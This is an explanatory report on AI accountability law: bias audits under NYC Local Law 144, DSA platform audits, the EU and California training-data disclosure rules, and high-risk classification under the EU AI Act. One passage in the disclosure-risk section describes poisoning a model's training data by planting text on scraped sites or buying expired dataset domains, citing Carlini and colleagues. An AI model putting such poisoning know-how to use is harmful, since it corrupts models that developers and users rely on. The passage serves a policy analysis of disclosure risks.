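Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to look for violations beyond those that people complain about, citing limited resources. This is a serious weakness because applicants who never hear about a tool cannot complain about it. All 32 companies in the review had published audits, so the review could not show how many employers had ignored the law completely.

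### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is a second test of compulsory audits, with much larger companies and wider duties. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 percent of the EU's population use each month, such as Facebook and TikTok. The companies that run them must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the Act, including its duties to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights, children and public debate. They must then publish the auditor's report.

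DSA auditors have to give an opinion on compliance, and they found failings. KPMG, one of the auditors, counted adverse or qualified reports for 18 of the 19 services in the first round, published in late 2024. Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments* described the reports and the platforms' own assessments, taken together, as the most comprehensive independent analysis of these services so far.

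Reviewers found much less depth in the parts about harm to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process for assessing risks. They rarely judged whether the platform had found the right risks or taken adequate measures. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, notes that the accounting firm EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation when it audited Facebook. Where the law requires Facebook to act "promptly", EY used Meta's own definition of the word. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, which decide what users see.

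*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok checked the same rules on recommendations, children and advertising, and finds that their methods were inconsistent and lacked technical depth. Auditors who rely on what a platform tells them can also repeat its mistakes. In earlier research that the paper cites, TikTok explained 34 percent of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", but those accounts had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to run simulated users and record what the platform shows them. For instance, an auditor could check the ban on using children's profiles to target advertising by giving several child accounts different interests and seeing whether the adverts match those interests.

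Several auditors gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, saying that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, gave its opinion anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising contributed to risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired BDO for the following year. BDO gave no opinion on the duties under investigation. X may have had other reasons for the change, but the DSA let it replace a critical auditor with one whose industry group advised withholding such opinions.

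Most of this criticism concerns the first two rounds, and auditors may have improved their methods since then. Companies published the 2026 reports late in the year (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*).

### Whether ethics audits change conduct

Critics use the term "audit washing" for audits that improve a company's reputation without changing what it does. Local Law 144 makes this easy because it requires companies only to publish a calculation. When it took effect, some news outlets wrongly reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software was free from racial and gender bias. Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the most flattering result.

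Mökander and colleagues accept that an audit cannot establish that a model is ethical in any universal sense, but argue that audits still help developers notice problems and force them to state trade-offs they would otherwise make silently. Wright and colleagues argue similarly that Local Law 144 pushes employers to measure their results and consider whether they need automated hiring tools. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. Nobody knows whether that reduced discrimination, since human recruiters can be biased too.

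The best evidence that an audit can change a product comes from facial analysis. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Error rates reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. In a follow-up the next year, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months and cut their errors for darker-skinned women by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31 and 22.5 percent for this group.

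This suggests that publicly comparing named companies had an effect, though it was not a controlled experiment. The researchers did not need the companies' permission or money. They had also measured an error that no company wanted to defend and that engineers could reduce. Local Law 144 offers few of these advantages. Its reports are hard to find, and it places no duties on the software vendors who could correct a biased model. X's response to FTI shows that publicity may not be enough when a company disputes the standard and the regulator has not yet acted.

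Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use it, and that employers send their reports to a central register. They also suggest a minimum impact ratio. This minimum would work better as a trigger for an investigation than for an automatic ban, because the ratio leaves out so much.

### Auditing a model with no single use

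Governance audits suit developers of general-purpose models because they examine how the company works, not what customers do with its model. Auditors can also test whether an irrelevant detail changes a model's output, for example by submitting the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. A consistent difference in scores would be direct evidence that the name affects them, which selection rates among real applicants cannot provide. But the result applies only to the kinds of jobs and instructions the auditor tested.

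The impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by another's, cannot be calculated for a model alone, because a model selects nobody until someone uses it to make decisions. Suppose a model scores CVs from 0 to 100. Forty percent of men and 36 percent of women score above 70, while 10 percent of men and 6 percent of women score above 90. An employer that interviews everyone above 70 has a ratio of 0.9, and one that interviews only those above 90 has a ratio of 0.6, even though the model and applicants are the same. The developer therefore cannot honestly certify that no use of its model will discriminate. It can publish its tests and known weaknesses, but the maker of the recruitment tool has to test the finished product, and the employer has to monitor the results.

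Many uses of a general-purpose model also produce no decisions for an auditor to count. A chatbot might give worse medical advice in one language than in another, or stereotype some groups. Researchers have built tests for stereotypes and offensive language, but people from different cultures disagree about what is offensive. Mökander and colleagues warn that filtering such language out of a model can suppress texts by or about marginalised groups.

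The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, so OpenAI will soon have to commission a yearly DSA audit of it. The audit will not cover a recruitment tool that another company builds on the model behind ChatGPT.

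## Requiring disclosure of training data

Training data are the text, images, sound and video that a model learns from. An auditor who finds that a model associates engineering with men will want to know what data it was trained on, but the leading developers describe their training data only in general terms. The EU AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has imposed a similar requirement since January 2026.

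### Who needs the information

A publisher checking whether a developer copied particular books needs an answer for each title, so a statement that the data "include books" doesn't help. Someone whose forum posts ended up in the data needs to search for their own name or account, and will want the answer kept private. A chatbot user may need to know only that the developer trains on conversations, so they can object or switch products.

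Auditors looking for bias need proportions and samples. If a developer reports that its data include 2 million CVs, an auditor still can't tell whether nine in ten of the engineers were men. Makers of recruitment tools have a similar interest in these details, because the AI Act will also set data-quality duties for high-risk systems such as theirs.

Evaluators need to know whether a model's training data included the questions used to test it, which is called benchmark contamination. Suppose a model would score 60 percent on a 100-question test without having trained on any of the questions, but its training data contained 30 of them with answers. It gets those 30 right and about 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72. To correct the score, an evaluator has to search the training data for the exact wording of each question.

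A safety regulator might ask whether the developer removed papers on making viruses more contagious, and which ones it missed. Answering requires the most detailed disclosure, and an attacker could use a public answer to find those papers.

One public document cannot meet all these needs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares current rules to nutrition labels and argues that they often fail to achieve their aims because policymakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

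### The European template

Developers must fill in the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty covers every general-purpose model on the EU market, including open-weight models, but developers have until August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025. The form covers all stages of training, but not documents that a system looks up while answering a question, unless the model learns from them.

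**General information.** The developer identifies itself and the model, then ticks one of three size bands for each type of data. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion for images, and 10,000 and 1 million hours for audio and video. The developer also describes the kinds of content and the languages, and gives the latest date of collection. The bands are so wide that a model trained on 11 trillion tokens falls in the same band as one trained on 100 trillion. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for choosing approximate ranges over the precise figures on size and composition that the group had proposed.

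**Public datasets.** The developer must name each "large" dataset that anyone can download free, and link to it where possible. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 percent of the public data of its type, such as text, used to train the model. A developer never has to name more than 33 public text datasets. If it used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 200,000 pirated books of 100,000 words each is only about 27 billion tokens, so it would be enough for the developer to describe it in general terms.

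**Private datasets.** The developer ticks yes or no to indicate whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and gives the type of data. The Commission doesn't ask for more because it reasons that rightsholders already know about their own contracts. The developer must list the main datasets from other private sources if they are publicly known, and otherwise describe them in general terms.

**Scraped data.** The developer names its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), describes how they treat paywalls and requests not to copy, and gives the collection dates. It must also list the top 10 percent of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. On the most natural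 reading, a large developer that scraped 4 million domains lists 400,000 of them, while a small company that scraped the same sites lists 1,000. Most personal blogs and artists' portfolios would be too small to appear on either list. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted site, but developers can refuse.

**User data.** The developer ticks a box to say whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, such as email or social media, and describes those services. It does not have to reveal how many conversations it used.

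**Synthetic and other data.** If another AI model generated some of the data, the developer must name that model, which reveals distillation (training one model on another's outputs). The developer must also give some information about any unreleased models it used to generate data. Otherwise it could train a private model on pirated books, have that model write new text, and report only the new text. Another field covers all other data, such as scanned paper documents and examples written by hired workers.

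EU copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out by reserving that right. The developer explains how its data processing respects those opt-outs and removes illegal content.

Developers can keep the exact mix of sources secret. The AI Office can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether a developer used a particular work.

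### What a publisher could learn

Suppose Northgate, a fictional developer, publishes the summary below, and a publisher of gardening books checks it. The publisher offers free sample chapters on its website, and pirates have posted its books on other sites. Common Crawl, listed in the table, is a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit updates regularly. Robots.txt is a file in which a website's owner asks crawlers to stay away.

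| Field | Northgate's entry | The publisher could learn | The publisher could not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Text: over 10 trillion tokens | That the dataset is very large | How much of it comes from books |
| Public datasets | A named Common Crawl snapshot; "smaller collections of books and articles" | Whether the snapshot contains its web pages | Whether the smaller collections contain its books |
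| Licensed data | Yes, text | That some rightsholders have licensed their work | Who they are and what they charged |
| Other private data | "Non-fiction from a data broker" | That it should ask about this source | The broker's name or the titles |
| Scraped data | NorthBot, January 2025 to March 2026; 400,000 domains | Whether its site is on the list, and whether NorthBot appears in its server logs | Whether its pages survived filtering |
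| User data | Chats with Northgate's chatbot | That Northgate trains on what users type | Whether users pasted in its chapters |
| Synthetic data | Text from a named rival model | Where to find the rival's summary | Whether the rival's model reproduced its books |
| Processing | Follows robots.txt; blocks known pirate sites | Whether its own opt-out should have worked | Whether NorthBot copied its books from a pirate site not on the blocklist |

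The publisher can learn a fair amount about its website from the summary, but almost nothing about its books, which are worth far more. It could use the summary to write a precise letter to Northgate or to decide whether a lawsuit is worth the cost, but not to prove copying.

### California's AB 2013

California's law covers anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use in the state, whatever the size of the company. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that it applies to systems released since January 2022, with exemptions for certain security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must post a "high-level summary" on its website covering 12 topics:

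- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, for which ranges are allowed, and the types
- whether the data include copyrighted or other protected material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data
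- when it collected them, and when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their training data includes copyrighted material or personal information, which the EU form does not. But it has no standard form, doesn't require a list of web domains, and sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law.

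PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic described their training data in broad terms, without detailing specific datasets. OpenAI's disclosure groups the data for all its systems into categories such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data.

xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025)). It claims the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech, is too vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which a state can require more easily than other speech, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have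 to reveal.

On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In his order, he criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As Popular AI reported, the court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

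The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, but Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a ruling that would undermine other disclosure laws, both existing and future. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes the free-speech group's own brief in the case, argues for a relaxed test when a law requires accurate information about a commercial product. California has a good argument that a high-level summary burdens xAI very little. The weakness in that argument, which Forrest raised, is that the 12 topics are open-ended, so a later attorney general could demand much more detail under the same wording.

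### How developers have complied in Europe

The largest developers disclosed little at first. After the EU duty began, OpenAI and Google released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of the training data, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search did find four from smaller developers and a similar document from Microsoft.

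They graded these five on up to 242 criteria, such as whether the developer had given contact details. They scored each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 and weighted it by importance. The transparency score covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and the usefulness score measures how easily readers can find and understand the information. Apertus, a Swiss family of open models, scored 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness, while Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 and 25 percent.

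Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, soon after enforcement began. It asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that these included developers that had published no summary.

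The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin group behind the grading method, runs a public tracker called *GPAI Training Transparency*. By early December, the tracker listed 80 summaries, and its preliminary count showed another 46 models without one, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The prospect of fines probably explains much of the increase, though developers also released many new models during the year. The table gives the tracker's grades for one model from each of eight developers.

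| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | C | C |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

Blankvoort and colleagues count the template's optional fields as if they were compulsory, so a developer can get a C without having broken the law. A summary can also score highly while disclosing little. Bria, an image company that reported using only licensed data, scored 87 and 95 percent because the template requires so little about licences. The graders cannot compare a summary with the data it describes, so a well-written but false summary could also get a high grade.

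The summaries' omissions are more informative than their grades. According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the domains it scraped, although the template explicitly requires this. Most of those that used Common Crawl did not give the version, so readers could not look up which pages it contained. Mistral had not named its crawler, and website owners need the name to block it. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them. With omissions like these, the publisher in the Northgate example would learn almost nothing about its own website.

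*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves and their use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the areas where companies disclosed least. The 2025 index added indicators on how companies acquire data and graded Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall does not mean that every company became more secretive. It came out before most of the EU summaries.

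### The case against disclosure

Developers spend heavily on finding and filtering data, and a competitor could save money by copying their choices. xAI argues that even a partial list of sources could reveal useful information to rivals. This is a good reason to protect the exact mix, the filtering methods and any obscure source that others have overlooked, but not to hide the use of Common Crawl, which every competitor knows about. The best summaries come mostly from small or open developers with few secrets to lose, so they show that a company can complete the template, but not that a frontier developer could do so without harming its business.

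Disclosure can also help attackers. Someone who knows which sites a developer scrapes can plant text there to corrupt the next model. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have taken control of 0.01 percent of some public image datasets by spending $60 on expired domains that the datasets linked to. Listing small or abandoned sites adds the most risk, because attackers can already guess that developers scrape famous ones.

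Privacy is a strong objection to publishing the training data themselves, which may include home addresses and posts about illnesses, but a much weaker objection to publishing a summary. Secrecy also harms privacy, because outsiders cannot find material that should not be in the data. In 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to images. It could do so because the dataset was open, but anyone else with the links could look for the same images.

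Developers also fear lawsuits. American law sets damages of at least $750 for each infringed work in most cases, if the owner registered the copyright in time. For the 200,000 pirated books in the earlier example, that would be at least $150 million. A developer that discloses voluntarily may be sued while a competitor that stays silent is not. A compulsory rule removes much of that disadvantage. Society has no interest in protecting a company from valid claims, and secrecy does not prevent lawsuits. Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books* reported that two publishers and a group of authors had sued over books they believe were pirated to train Grok.

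### Compromises

Developers could offer a search page where website owners could check whether the developer had scraped their domain. The page could require proof of ownership, such as a code placed on the site, to stop rivals from testing millions of domains. The search would help owners of small sites, which the 10 percent list mostly leaves out. It wouldn't find copies of a book on someone else's site, so publishers would also need a way to submit passages for the developer to match against its training data.

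Regulators or vetted researchers could examine the data under confidentiality to check for bias, contamination and safety problems. The Digital Services Act already gives vetted researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. A researcher could run searches on the developer's premises and take away only aggregate figures, such as the share of CVs from women. An evaluator could submit test questions and receive a count of matches in the data. The developer would need to keep an exact copy of the data it used, and someone other than the developer should choose the researchers. The public would still have to trust conclusions it could not check, as with METR's redacted evidence.

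Auditors could also check the developer's public statements, since a developer's disclosures may be incomplete even in court. In a copyright case against Meta, the company identified only nine magazine issues, spanning 17 years, as training material. The judge said this "seems rather fanciful to me", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

Sampling would not be enough to verify a claim that a dataset contains no pirated books. If an auditor reads 3,000 random documents and finds no pirated books, they can be 95 percent confident that such books make up less than about 0.1 percent of the documents. In a dataset of 10 billion documents, that could still be close to 10 million pirated books. The auditor would do better to search the whole dataset for passages from a few thousand books known to circulate on pirate sites.

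The domain search would be the cheapest of these measures, and the Commission already recommends something similar. Making it compulsory would help website owners more than adding detail to the public summary would. Confidential access costs more and is most useful for questions that can't be answered without the text itself.

### Why data reveal little about dangerous abilities

Two models trained on the same data can have very different abilities. Suppose one has 1 billion parameters and another has 400 billion, and both train on the same 15 trillion tokens. The larger model takes 400 times as much compute to train. Their data summaries could be identical, even though only the larger model might be able to plan a cyberattack.

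A model can combine harmless facts from thousands of ordinary textbooks and code libraries, so no single source has to look suspicious. A developer might also use one sentence about synthetic data to describe months of reinforcement learning on finding software flaws.

Disclosure is more informative about what a developer has removed from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dangerous biology out of the pretraining data of several small models. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject and made it harder to restore through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence of such filtering, especially before a developer releases a model's weights. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search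 tool. The regulator would therefore have to test a model with the tools its users will have to find out what it can do in practice.

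## Classifying an AI system as high-risk under the EU AI Act

Article 6 of the EU AI Act sets out two routes by which an AI system can be classified as high-risk. The system can be part of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that already needs safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I, or it can have a use listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. The training data and abilities of the underlying model don't determine the classification. A provider has to check both routes before it puts a system on the market.

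The Act required the European Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. In September, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still offered only the draft, although the consultation had closed on 23 July. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, there is no formal timetable for adopting a final version. The draft is the best guide to how regulators will apply Article 6, but it predates the July 2026 amendment, so providers have to read it alongside the new text.

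### Is it an AI system?

The amended Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The word "infers" excludes a lot of ordinary software. A spreadsheet that rejects everyone with less than five years' experience is not an AI system, because it follows a rule that a person wrote. A program that has learned whom to reject from past hiring decisions is an AI system. Both might reject the same applicants, who can challenge either under discrimination law, but only the second can be high-risk.

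The Act also leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and those developed and used solely for scientific research.

### What is its intended purpose?

Classification depends on the use the provider describes, so the provider has to classify the system before the first sale. A customer's misuse does not change the provider's classification, but the European Commission points out that a customer who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose may take on a provider's duties under Article 25. The supermarket chain from the recruitment example would be in this position if it bought a general writing assistant and set it up to rank applicants.

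Human review does not change an AI system's purpose. A CV-ranking tool is still a recruitment tool if a manager makes the final choice. In the European Commission's draft, human involvement matters only when a provider claims one of the exceptions, and adding a person to the process is not enough to qualify for one.

A provider also cannot avoid the category by dividing a product into harmless-looking parts. One module might extract skills from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third rank the applicants. The Commission would assess all three as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A part can stay outside the category only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into those decisions.

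### Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one?

Annex I lists laws, not products. They cover machinery, toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it meets two conditions:

1. It is itself a product under one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product.
2. The law requires a third-party conformity assessment of the product, usually by a notified body.

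It makes no difference whether the AI comes built into the product or arrives later as a software update.

A component can count as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens when it fails. The European Commission gives the example of a camera system that stops a robot when a person enters its work area, which qualifies because its purpose is to prevent injury. A system that controls a lift's doors qualifies even if it is meant only to keep the lift running efficiently, because a fault could crush someone's arm. An AI system that recommends music in a toy meets neither test.

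The July 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), wrote much of this into the Act. It explains that the old definition of a safety component was unclear and could have made too many systems high-risk. Article 6 now excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

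A household gas boiler illustrates both the exclusion and its limit. AI that adjusts the burner to save fuel has an efficiency purpose, but it is still a safety component if a fault could produce carbon monoxide. AI that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because a fault would leave them with a cold house or a larger bill.

The second condition depends on the product law. Some laws let manufacturers assess simple, low-risk products themselves, and AI in those products is not high-risk by this route. Others require an outside assessor (a notified body) unless the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that products can meet to be presumed compliant. Under the draft, AI in these products, such as toys, stays high-risk even if the manufacturer follows the standards and avoids the outside assessor. The amendment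 also excludes products that need outside assessment only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to some products classified as high-risk, including cars and aircraft. Instead, lawmakers are supposed to add similar requirements to the laws for each industry.

### Is the use on the Annex III list?

Annex III covers eight areas, and a system used in one of them is high-risk under the annex only if its purpose matches a listed use. Most of the contrasting examples in the last column come from the draft guidelines or the Act's preamble.

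| Area | A use on the list | A nearby use that is not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database | Following someone by the colour of their jacket |
| Critical infrastructure | Serving as a safety component in the water supply | Serving only to protect a water company from hackers |
| Education and vocational training | Choosing applicants for a university | Timetabling lectures |
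| Employment, management of workers and access to self-employment | Ranking job applicants | Helping an applicant tailor a CV |
| Essential private and public services | Giving a person a credit score | Valuing the house that secures a loan |
| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence for the police | Detecting money laundering to meet an accounting firm's own legal duties |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping officials examine asylum applications | Verifying travel documents |
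| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a judge apply the law to the facts of a case | Anonymising court decisions |

The accounting firm's software is not on the Annex III list because the firm is acting for itself. If the police had delegated the work to the firm, the European Commission would treat the firm as acting on their behalf. Being on the list also does not make a use legal. Police use of facial recognition, for example, can be high-risk under Annex III and still break a national law or one of the Act's prohibitions.

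### Does an exception apply?

Under Article 6(3), a provider may treat a system listed in Annex III as not high-risk if the system meets at least one of four conditions. These exceptions do not apply to systems classified through the Annex I route. The examples come from the European Commission's draft.

| Exception | Example that qualifies | Example that does not |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the year group applied for | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
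| (b) It improves the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review | Comparing an official's completed decisions with earlier ones | Working out criteria from earlier decisions and proposing a new assessment |
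| (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving a benefits official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending whether to grant the benefit |

The Commission wants providers to read all four conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. They share the idea that the system must not materially influence the outcome. The draft has no separate test of how dangerous a system is, so a system that meets one of the conditions can be exempt even if some risk remains, while a fairly harmless one that meets none stays high-risk.

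### Does the system profile people?

No exception applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their performance at work, health, finances or reliability. Software that checks shipping containers for customs using routes and descriptions of goods does not profile anyone, because it assesses the goods. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling either, unless the system draws conclusions about them.

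A system can lose the exception by profiling someone other than the person the decision is about. The European Commission describes a tool that looks for inconsistencies in a company's hiring decisions and also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The tool might otherwise meet condition (c), but it loses the exception because it profiles the recruiters. A version that works only on anonymised records of past decisions keeps the exception.

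This limit may rule out one of the Act's own examples. The preamble suggests that a tool for spotting anomalies in a teacher's grading could qualify under condition (c), but if the tool evaluates how a named teacher performs, it seems to meet the definition of profiling. The provider would have a stronger claim if the tool only flagged unusual grades for someone to check.

Most systems that assess a person using personal data will fail this test, so the exceptions are mainly useful for tools that handle documents, appointments or completed decisions.

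### What must the provider document and register?

A provider that claims an exception must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must give the assessment to national authorities on request. The European Commission expects the document to state the system's intended purpose, why the system falls under Annex III, which exception applies and why, and why the system does not profile people.

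The provider must also register the exempt system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed dropping this duty in November 2025, but lawmakers kept it and simplified the information providers must submit. According to the European Union, registration remains crucial for supervision and public accountability. Customers can also use the database to check a seller's claim that its recruitment tool is exempt.

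These duties apply only to systems that fall under Annex III. A provider that concludes its system is not listed there does not have to write an assessment or register the system.

### Five cases

The small firm's CV-ranking tool is high-risk because it is an AI system whose stated purpose is recruitment. The European Commission lists tools that score or rank candidates among its examples of high-risk systems, even when recruiters can overrule them. The tool also profiles applicants by evaluating them from their personal data, so no exception can apply.

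A tool that only removes **duplicate job applications** is not high-risk. The Act's preamble names the detection of duplicates as a narrow procedural task, but removing an application goes further than marking it. Deleting exact copies harms no applicant, but if the tool deletes the later of two applications because they are similar, an applicant could lose a corrected CV, and the exception for such tasks would be doubtful. The provider should document and register the tool in any case. The exception would not apply if the provider built the tool into the ranking system and the combination influenced who got an interview.

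An AI system that scores the credit of mortgage applicants is high-risk because Annex III names credit scoring and the system evaluates each person's finances. Annex III exempts systems for detecting financial fraud, and the Commission's draft also excludes systems that assess companies or decide only on loans for holidays. Sole traders are harder to classify. The Commission counts them as natural persons, yet in one example it concludes that a system scoring the owner of an unincorporated business from business data alone does not evaluate a natural person. A bank that added the owner's personal spending to the data would have little basis for relying on that example.

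A **medical imaging aid** that marks possible tumours for a radiologist is high-risk under Annex I. It is itself a medical device, so it does not also have to be a safety component. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs diagnosis in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess devices in those classes. The aid is high-risk even if a radiologist checks every result or its task is merely preparatory, because the Article 6(3) exceptions do not apply to Annex I systems. A program that only books scanner appointments is not a medical device, so it would not be high-risk under Annex I.

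The **general-purpose chatbot** is also high-risk if its provider advertises it for almost any task, because under the European Commission's draft, a ban on high-risk uses in the terms of service does not count if the advertising contradicts it. A ban on use in hiring would also leave other listed uses open, such as marking exams or scoring credit. The provider would have a much better case against this classification if its advertising, instructions and contracts described a narrower product and excluded every high-risk use. This is the least certain of the five verdicts, because it depends on the Commission's reading of "intended purpose" and a court might give more weight to an express ban.

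### How many systems are high-risk

In its 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal, the Commission assumed that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. It used this range to estimate costs, without having classified a sample of real systems.

In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to determine which of 106 AI systems would count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. Companies used these systems in areas such as personnel, finance and customer service.

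| Classification | Share | Approximate number of systems |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% | 19 |
| Not high-risk | 42% | 45 |
| Unclear | 40% | 42 |

The share of high-risk systems in this sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 percent, if none of the unclear systems were high-risk, to 58 percent, if all of them were. Even the lower figure is above the Commission's range. But appliedAI looked only at business systems, while a count of all AI would include spam filters and video games, which are rarely high-risk. With a sample of 106, chance could also move the 18 percent figure about seven points either way.

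The large number of unclear cases is the more useful finding. Much of the doubt concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety, where the draft law used broad terms. The study predates the final Act, with its current exceptions and profiling rule, and the guidelines by three years. The many examples in the draft guidelines would probably settle some of the 42 unclear cases. The EU database will eventually provide better numbers, but only for systems that providers choose to declare.

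### How the Commission can change the list

The Commission can amend Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within a set period, normally three months. It can add or modify a use only if the use falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed.

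To judge the risk, the Commission must consider the factors listed in Article 7. They include how widely people use the system, how independently it acts, whether it has already caused harm, and whether the people affected can opt out or have the result reversed. They also include any imbalance of power, the system's benefits, and the protection other EU laws already provide.

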